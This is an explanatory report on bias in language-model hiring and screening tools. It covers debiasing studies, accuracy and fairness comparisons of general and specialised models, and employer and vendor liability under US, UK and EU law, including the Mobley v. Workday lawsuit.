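Shrestha and Srinivasan (2025), in *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions*, let the developer choose what counts as unbiased. The target for each profession can be an equal split between men and women or the real split in American employment statistics. Their measure of bias for one profession is

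½ Σ *t* log(*t* ÷ *m*)

where *t* is the target share for a gender, *m* is the model's share, and the sum covers men and women. Dental assistants are 92% women. Against the real split, a model that associates the job equally with both sexes scores 0.21, while one that gives women 90% scores 0.001. The even-handed model counts as the biased one.

Fine-tuning to reduce this measure removed nearly all the bias from three BERT-type models when the target was equality, and 30% to 75% of it when the target was the real workforce. Two small Llama models already showed no bias when measured against equality, and fine-tuning brought them 50% to 62% closer to the real workforce. These gains extended to professions and sentence patterns not used in training, and the models kept their general language ability.

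The real split would be the wrong target for a model that judges applicants. The clean result for Llama against the equal target is also weak evidence about hiring. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models, chose the woman for only 31% of construction jobs in the Indian study.

Papers on more recent training methods report larger gains. *Self-Debias* (2026) trains a model to correct biased reasoning in its own answers. This training raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on the paper's tests from 52.3 to 81.5, whereas asking the original model to correct itself lowered its score by 9.5 points.

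### Side effects and lost accuracy

A model can become less biased by becoming worse at language. StereoSet's combined score tries to catch this. It multiplies the percentage of items in which the model prefers a sensible sentence to an irrelevant one, *L*, by a measure of balance:

*L* × min(*S*, 100 − *S*) ÷ 50

Here *S* is the bias score from the checkpoint study, and its ideal value is 50. A model with an *L* of 90 and an *S* of 60 has a combined score of 72. If debiasing brings *S* to 50 but *L* falls to 70, the combined score drops to 70.

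Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested four bias remedies for side effects in ten models with up to seven billion parameters. They aimed each remedy at one category (gender, race, religion or profession) and then measured bias in all four categories. Reducing the chosen bias frequently increased another or made the model less coherent. An employer that treats a model for gender bias could therefore increase its religious bias, and would not find out without testing for both. Two of the remedies edited activations, one added instructions, and one, BiasEdit, changed a small part of the model's parameters; none was ordinary fine-tuning. The religion test had only 78 items, so small changes in its results mean little.

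The loss of ability seems to depend on the method. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that its own training method changed *L* by 0.2 to 1.42 points, whereas BiasEdit lowered it significantly in every model. This comparison comes from the inventors of one of the two methods. *Open-DeBias* (2025) reports that training on multiple-choice questions also reduced bias on other kinds of task and left general ability intact, though the models were small and older.

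Other gains disappear when the measure changes. The penalised model described earlier looked fair in multiple-choice tests but not in free writing. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) had a model rewrite pairs of messages addressed to men and women, or to different age groups. Edits that narrowed the gap on a word-based index of persuasive language widened the average difference in tone and force, as rated by models that had no part in choosing the edits. The experiment concerned finished text about climate change, but a supplier that reports only the score it trained for could mislead buyers in the same way.

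### Eightfold's Match Score

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) provides the most direct comparison of a purpose-built hiring model with general ones. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues compared Match Score, which was trained on hiring data, with nine general models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They all work for Eightfold, the recruitment software company that sells Match Score.

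Software first removed names, locations and contact details from the CVs. Each model then scored how well the candidate suited the job, and the researchers treated candidates as selected if they scored at or above the model's median. They counted a candidate as successful if the employer had, for example, interviewed them on site or made them an offer.

The accuracy column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one. Guessing would give 0.5. The other columns give the lowest impact ratio for any group.

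| Model | Accuracy (AUC) | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
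| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.74 | 0.907 | 0.667 | 0.666 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.928 | 0.689 | 0.673 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score was the most accurate and had the highest ratios for race and for race and gender combined, though GPT-4o and o3-mini did slightly better on gender alone. Match Score's lead on race is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error is 0.06 for its ratio and 0.04 for that of DeepSeek R1, the best general model.

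These low ratios are consistent with the small gaps in many name-swapping audits, which compared identical CVs. Anzenberg and colleagues compared real applicants, whose CVs differ in qualifications and in proxies for group membership, so their figures measure unequal outcomes. The worst results also come from a few groups. GPT-4o selected Asian candidates most often. Relative to their selection rate, the ratio was 0.936 for Hispanic candidates, 0.860 for Black candidates, and 0.774 for Native Americans and Alaska Natives, the only racial group below four-fifths.

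The design favoured Match Score in accuracy because Match Score was trained on earlier hiring data, while the general models had no examples of what these employers wanted. The paper also doesn't say whether the recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings when they chose whom to interview. If they had, part of its accuracy would come from recruiters following its ratings.

The cut-offs make the impact ratios hard to compare. Many candidates tied at the median, so GPT-4o selected about 68% of both men and women, Match Score selected 60% of men and 64% of women, and Llama 4 Maverick selected 56% of men and 52% of women. Impact ratios tend to fall as selection gets stricter, and an employer with hundreds of applicants may advance only a tenth of them. The results don't show whether Match Score would stay close to parity at that rate.

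An independent test would use employers that had never seen Match Score's ratings, give the general models some past decisions to learn from, and select the same share of candidates with every model. It would also include current models, since all nine in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier.

### Other specialised screening tools

A specialised tool is not always more accurate than a general one. Ul Haq and colleagues, who don't work for JEV's maker, also tested whether the four models they studied could tell suitable CVs from unsuitable ones in 1,759 pairs of CVs and jobs. The AUC was 0.632 for JEV, 0.636 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.647 for GPT-6 Luna, differences small enough to be due to chance. JEV was cheaper, at 14 cents per thousand CVs, compared with 73 cents for Luna and $9.32 for Sol.

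Laya, an open decision model built on a small general text model, scored 0.520, barely better than guessing. It gave the same CV exactly the same score every time, but adding a single line with a name or an identity to a CV pushed between 12% and 24% of its top-five candidates off the shortlist, whichever group the line suggested.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of a fine-tuned model that ranks CVs by how closely they match a job description. Most of the researchers work for ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, so the audit isn't independent. They took 100 invented candidates for five jobs and added details suggesting sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. Scores and shortlists stayed within the researchers' limits, but results were borderline for how far candidates moved in the ranking and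 for the ranking's quality. One of the borderline results came from the neutral CVs, which lacked these details, so identity can't explain it. The audit didn't cover religion. It also didn't test the model before fine-tuning, so it can't show whether fine-tuning helped.

### The case for specialised models

The argument that a specialised model will be less biased has three premises:

1. A general model's bias comes from general text.
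2. A field's own data is less biased.
3. Training on the field's data displaces what the model learned before.

The experiment that swapped pronouns in pretraining text showed that general text can cause gender bias about jobs. Later stages can also add bias. Post-training widened the penalty for older applicants in most of the models that Bone and colleagues tested, and an employer's prompt can create a gap between groups. A supplier could therefore pretrain a model only on accountancy documents and still bring bias back by post-training it on the same public example answers that other suppliers use.

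Models trained on data from a specific field can be biased too. The clearest example is Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool, which learned to penalise the word "women's". It was trained on applications to the company, which are about as specialised as training data can be, so the bias can't have come from a general model's web text.

In a hypothetical example, a company receives 800 applications from men and 200 from equally good women, and its recruiters interview 30% of the men and 20% of the women. A model trained to predict these decisions will be more accurate if it marks down anything that appears mainly on women's CVs, so the better it predicts the decisions, the more closely it reproduces the recruiters' bias.

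Field data can still be better than web text if somebody has checked it. Records of job performance are usually a better guide than records of whom recruiters liked, although managers' appraisals can be biased too. Similarly, text from a language or faith community may describe its members more accurately than outsiders do, but may still contain the community's own assumptions about women, caste or other faiths.

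The evidence on displacement is mixed, and most of it goes against the premise. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the example answers used to fine-tune two models, the resulting models resembled their base models more than they resembled models trained on the same examples. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) compared three open decision models with the general models they were built on. One test asked 570 questions about gender that the text didn't answer, such as which of two people was the secretary, so the right response was that there wasn't enough information. The table gives the result for each general model, followed by the result for the decision model built on it.

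| Decision model | Named a person anyway | Share of those answers that fitted the stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider (on Qwen3.8 27B) | 2% → 8% | 85% → 81% |
| clef-flash (on Qwen3.5 9B) | 9% → 33% | 77% → 76% |
| Kev (on Qwen3.5 4B) | 48% → 13% | 61% → 59% |

Specialised training made some models guess much more often and others much less often, but it hardly changed which way their guesses leaned. Havinga treats the comparison as only indicative, because the general models had to answer in a different format. The makers had also trained the specialised models to give decisions in a fixed form rather than to be fair, so the result doesn't show what training against bias could do.

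The pattern was the same for religion. Across JEV and five open decision models, when a model named a person in response to an unanswerable question about religion, its answer fitted the stereotype between 66% and 100% of the time. JEV named a person least often, in only 6% of those questions.

The leanings had small effects on decisions. Havinga also asked the six models to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about people, such as whether to approve a loan or a visa. Five of the models favoured women over men, by at most 1.5 percentage points on average, and switching the person from a man to a woman changed between 1% and 3.5% of decisions.

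Makers of decision models advise customers to act only on confident answers. Applying this rule in the gender test removed many of the guesses, but stereotyped guesses were more likely to remain. In IBM's granite-switch, they rose from 76% to 85% of the total. An employer that follows the advice would make fewer unfounded decisions, but a larger share of them would fit a stereotype.

A purpose-built model trained from scratch has no earlier learning to displace, so its fairness depends on the field data and how its developer uses them. If the supplier of a fine-tuned model names the base model, an employer can submit the same pairs of CVs to both models to check directly whether fine-tuning has displaced what the base model learned.

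## Legal responsibility for a biased tool

An employer that buys a biased screening tool is usually liable for the resulting discrimination, even if the supplier promised that the tool was fair. The main legal question in *Mobley v. Workday*, an American lawsuit filed in 2023, is whether the supplier is also liable. As of December 2026, no court had decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

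### The employer, the vendor and the developer

American discrimination law applies to an employer's selection process no matter who designed it. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) quotes a lawyer who warns that the EEOC holds employers liable for their vendors' mistakes. In Britain, the *Equality Act* makes employers liable for their own decisions and for what their employees and agents do on their behalf.

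A vendor's liability is less settled. Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer, and the federal statutes on age and disability discrimination have similar wording. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) argues that this wording covers a vendor whose software decides which applicants advance. At common law, an agent acts on someone else's behalf and under their control, and both sides consent to this. Control is the difficult part, because an employer can't see how a vendor's model scores people. Chang replies that the employer can still switch the feature off, override it or end the contract, and that a right of control counts even if the employer never uses it.

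Under Chang's test, a vendor's liability depends on how much weight its software's output carries. The vendor is an agent if its software rejects people before anyone reads their CVs, but not if it only supplies a database of candidates. It is also an agent if recruiters are free to ignore its scores but almost never do. Applying the test would therefore require evidence of how recruiters behave. The experiment in which people copied moderately biased recommendations almost exactly suggests that recruiters' freedom to disagree may have little effect on their decisions.

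The model's developer is the hardest party to hold liable. Chang argues that an employer who downloads an open model and runs it on CVs is solely liable, because the employer never delegated anything to the model's publisher. By the same reasoning, a company such as OpenAI would probably not be liable when a recruiter writes the prompt and judges the answer. British law prohibits knowingly helping someone discriminate, but a developer may not know that an employer is using its model to screen applicants.

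### What each side must prove

When an American claim of intentional discrimination lacks direct evidence, courts usually follow three steps. The applicant first shows that they were qualified and were rejected in circumstances that suggest discrimination. The employer then gives a lawful reason, and the applicant must prove that this reason is a pretext. This test is poorly suited to a biased model because the people who bought it may not have intended to discriminate. Most American claims about hiring software therefore rely on disparate impact, which does not require proof of intent.

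A claimant in Britain doesn't need to prove intent, but must first prove facts from which a tribunal could conclude, without another explanation, that discrimination occurred. The employer must then prove that it didn't discriminate. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021) that the claimant must still prove those facts first, so a rejection email and a foreign name are not enough. A test in which the employer's model rejected Fatima's CV and accepted the same CV from Emily would probably be enough. The employer would then struggle to prove that the name played no part, because the reasons a model gives are unreliable, as Claude Sonnet 4's were.

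Once an American applicant has shown disparate impact, the employer's defence depends on the characteristic at issue. Under Title VII, the employer must show business necessity, but in an age case it only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

In Britain, claimants in an indirect discrimination case don't have to explain why a rule disadvantages their group, which helps when nobody can explain a model's scores. The Supreme Court decided this in *Essop v Home Office* (2017), where ethnic minority and older civil servants had failed a promotion test more often than others and nobody knew why. Claimants still need figures showing the disadvantage, and an applicant who sees only their own result doesn't have them.

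### *Mobley v. Workday*, 2023 to 2026

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software. Every application failed, some within hours. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* recounts that the EEOC then supported him. In July 2024, Lin dismissed the intentional discrimination claims and let the disparate impact claims proceed. She accepted that Workday could be an agent because, according to the complaint, its software was "participating in the decision-making process" and not just applying employers' criteria.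 At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so Lin ruled only that the theory was legally possible and did not decide whether Workday had acted as an agent.

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, called a collective. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) explains that the standard at this stage is close to plausibility, and that certification only leads to a notice inviting people to join. Workday had argued that applicants' qualifications and employers' use of the tools varied too much for a joint claim. Lin replied that everyone in the group shared the alleged injury of having to compete "on unequal footing".

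The number of applicants who might join the lawsuit against Workday attracted attention. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes a Workday filing that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected" using its software, while Chang gives the same figure for applications processed. Either way, the figure is not a count of applications rejected by AI. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to Employment Law Worldview's *When Artificial Intelligence Discriminates*, and more than 15,000 did.

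Workday also argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, HR Dive reported, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

In her 22 June 2026 ruling on the third amended complaint, Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's discrimination law doesn't protect people who live and apply for jobs elsewhere, according to *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood add in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under this law Workday would be liable for its own conduct, whether or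 not its customers were liable.

Lin also let one plaintiff, who has asthma and survived cancer, argue that the software uses medical leave and patterns of treatment as proxies for disability. The table shows where the main claims stand.

| Allegation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Workday intended to discriminate | Dismissed in July 2024 |
| Workday acted as the employers' agent | Allowed to proceed, not proved |
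| The tools disadvantage Black applicants, women, people over 40 and disabled people | Allowed to proceed, not proved |
| Workday broke California law from its headquarters | Allowed to proceed, not proved |
| The tools disadvantage Asian American applicants | Dismissed in June 2026 because the plaintiff had no permission to add the claim |
| Workday is liable as an employer for using the tools on its own applicants | Dismissed in June 2026 for the same reason |

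On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, as Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. In two filings on 10 November, Workday opposed the class action and asked Lin to break up the age collective, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined the collective. If Lin breaks it up, its members would have to sue individually, and the question of whether the tools are biased would remain unsettled. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

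Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. Most job applications fail at any employer, so a list of failures from both groups can't show whether the feature made failure more likely for older people. Equal rejection rates for comparable applicants in the two groups would be strong evidence that it didn't.

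A more serious problem for the plaintiffs is missing data. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained doesn't include it. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data. Workday could also withhold its own bias tests as privileged, because its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. The company can therefore say publicly that it tests its tools rigorously without showing the plaintiffs what the tests found.

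### Is a language model involved?

Most of the case seems to concern older kinds of software. The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match extracts skills from a job advertisement and a CV, then rates the match from "strong" to "low". Spotlight grades how well an application fits a vacancy, and Fetch suggests past applicants for new ones. The court's 2025 order describes Candidate Skills Match as AI but doesn't identify it as a language model.

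Spotlight has since changed. Workday announced in a release note, *Wednesday, 5th August* (2026), that a large language model would compare each required qualification with the CV, replacing Spotlight's previous matching and grading. The people who joined the age collective had applied before then, so a ruling on their applications would provide little evidence about bias in language models. But a ruling that a vendor can be an agent would apply equally to the new version.

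The dispute over identity cues is relevant to both kinds of software. The plaintiffs argue that Mobley's CV could have revealed his race because it listed Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. Workday's *Responsible AI with HiredScore*, a datasheet for the product family that includes Spotlight, claims that the software ignores university names. If the new version passes the whole CV to a language model, that claim needs testing again.

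### New York City and Connecticut

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, applies to software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates before using the tool. The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply, although the result might help somebody sue.

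City rules treat a tool as substantially assisting a decision only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides a human conclusion. Recruiters who feel in control may decide that their tool falls outside the law. HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024, maintained that the law didn't apply to Spotlight or Fetch but audited them anyway.

New York City's enforcement has been weak. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, citing misrouted complaints and superficial checks. City officials reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate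 violation. The city has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which the governor signed in May 2026, has barred employers since 1 October 2026 from defending themselves against discrimination claims by arguing that they used automated software. The state's human rights commission may take anti-bias testing into account, but testing doesn't guarantee protection. From October 2027, employers must also tell people about the tool, its purpose and the kinds of data it uses. Mills presents the ban on the defence as the strictest rule on employers' liability in any state. The ban's practical effect may be small, because employers were already responsible for their selection procedures.

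California regulations that took effect in October 2025 changed vendors' legal position more directly. They define an agent to include anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including through an automated system.

### The European Union and Britain

The EU AI Act classifies software for recruiting, promoting, dismissing or evaluating workers as high-risk, whether or not it contains a language model. The provider, normally the vendor, must check its data for biases likely to cause discrimination, keep technical documentation, and design the system so people can oversee it. The employer must assign trained staff to oversee the system, monitor how it performs, keep its logs and inform the people it affects. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank CVs can become the provider and take on both sets of duties.

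The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and 2 December 2027 became the expected date for recruitment systems. Some bans already apply, including one on inferring a person's race or religion from biometric data such as a face photograph. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. It also doesn't provide compensation for rejected applicants, who have to seek it under national discrimination law.

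Britain has no comparable statute on AI. The *Equality Act* covers a decision made with a model like any other decision, and private employers have no general duty to audit their tools. Data protection law lets people contest a significant decision made entirely by software and ask for a human to review it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, audited suppliers of recruitment tools in 2024. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out people with certain protected characteristics and others guessed gender and ethnicity from names. The regulator told suppliers to test for bias and correct it, but its audits covered only companies that agreed to take part.

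### Whether an audit would find the measured gaps

An impact-ratio audit can easily miss a small but consistent gap, because the ratio doesn't reflect the number of decisions it is based on, and New York's law doesn't require a test of statistical significance. Audits under the law also normally use real applicants instead of matched CVs, so even a low ratio can't show whether names affected the scores.

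For tools that give scores, the city's method can hide a large gap. It compares the share of each group that scores above the median, while an employer may interview only the top tenth. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1. But if the 200 highest scorers are 120 men and 80 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.67.

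Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports that an audit of applications in the New York area from September 2025 to February 2026 found no evidence of disparate impact. The audit covered only the five job profiles with the most applications and left out people who hadn't stated their race or gender. All the applications predate the language model that Workday added in August 2026, so the audit can't show whether the current version is fair.

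Local Law 144 doesn't require results by age, disability or religion, so an audit would miss both the penalty for older applicants that Bone and colleagues measured and the discrimination alleged in the main claim in *Mobley*.

A lower pay estimate wouldn't appear in such an audit either, since the man and the woman may both have been hired. Discrimination law can still apply. In Britain, a woman paid less than a man for equal work can claim the difference unless her employer proves that a factor other than sex caused it. But she first has to find out what he earns. If the low figure came from a chatbot she consulted herself, she has no obvious claim under employment law. She might argue that the chatbot's provider discriminated in a service to the public, which the *Equality Act* also forbids, though that argument seems untested.

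When a manager signs a job reference drafted by a language model, it becomes the employer's act, so a woman could have a claim if the draft was worse because of her sex. To prove it, she would need the references of comparable men, or a test that gave the model the same notes under a man's name. Employers can run that test much more easily than she can. An employer testing to satisfy the law will learn more from comparing matched references than from an impact ratio, which compares selection rates, because a reference doesn't produce a selection rate.

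### Gaps in favour of women or minorities

Title VII protects men and white people as well as women and minorities. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a rule that had required members of majority groups to produce extra evidence. If a model rejects a man because of his name, he still has to prove intent to claim disparate treatment, or show a significant disparity to claim disparate impact. An instruction in the prompt to prefer women would help him prove intent. Records showing that the employer knew the tool favored women and kept it might also help.

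American courts have allowed limited, temporary plans to correct a clear imbalance in jobs that had traditionally excluded a group, but an accidental preference in a model is not such a plan. An employer also cannot rely on interviewers' opposite bias to cancel out the model's. Chang cites *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that a discriminatory step in a selection process is unlawful even if the overall result is balanced.

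Correcting a tool can also create liability. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city discarded the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates passed. The Supreme Court ruled that this discriminated against those who had passed, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer faces less legal risk if it tests several models and chooses the fairest before using one on real applicants.

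Age is an exception. The federal statute protects workers aged 40 and over and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2004, has allowed employers to favour older workers over younger ones. British law protects people of every age, although an employer can try to justify treating age groups differently.

British law treats most gaps the same way whichever group they disadvantage. The main exception is disability, where an employer may treat a disabled person more favourably than someone who isn't disabled. The *Equality Act* also permits an employer to choose a candidate from an under-represented or disadvantaged group over another who is equally qualified. The employer must decide each case on its merits, and the choice must be a proportionate way to address the disadvantage.

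Reaching a pass mark doesn't make candidates equally qualified. In 2019 an employment tribunal found that Cheshire Police had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man. The force had treated 127 candidates who passed an interview as equal and then given preference to some from under-represented groups. An employer that did the same with all the candidates a language model scored 7 out of 10 would face a similar objection. A preference hidden in the score itself would be even harder to defend, because nobody at the employer would have decided it was needed.
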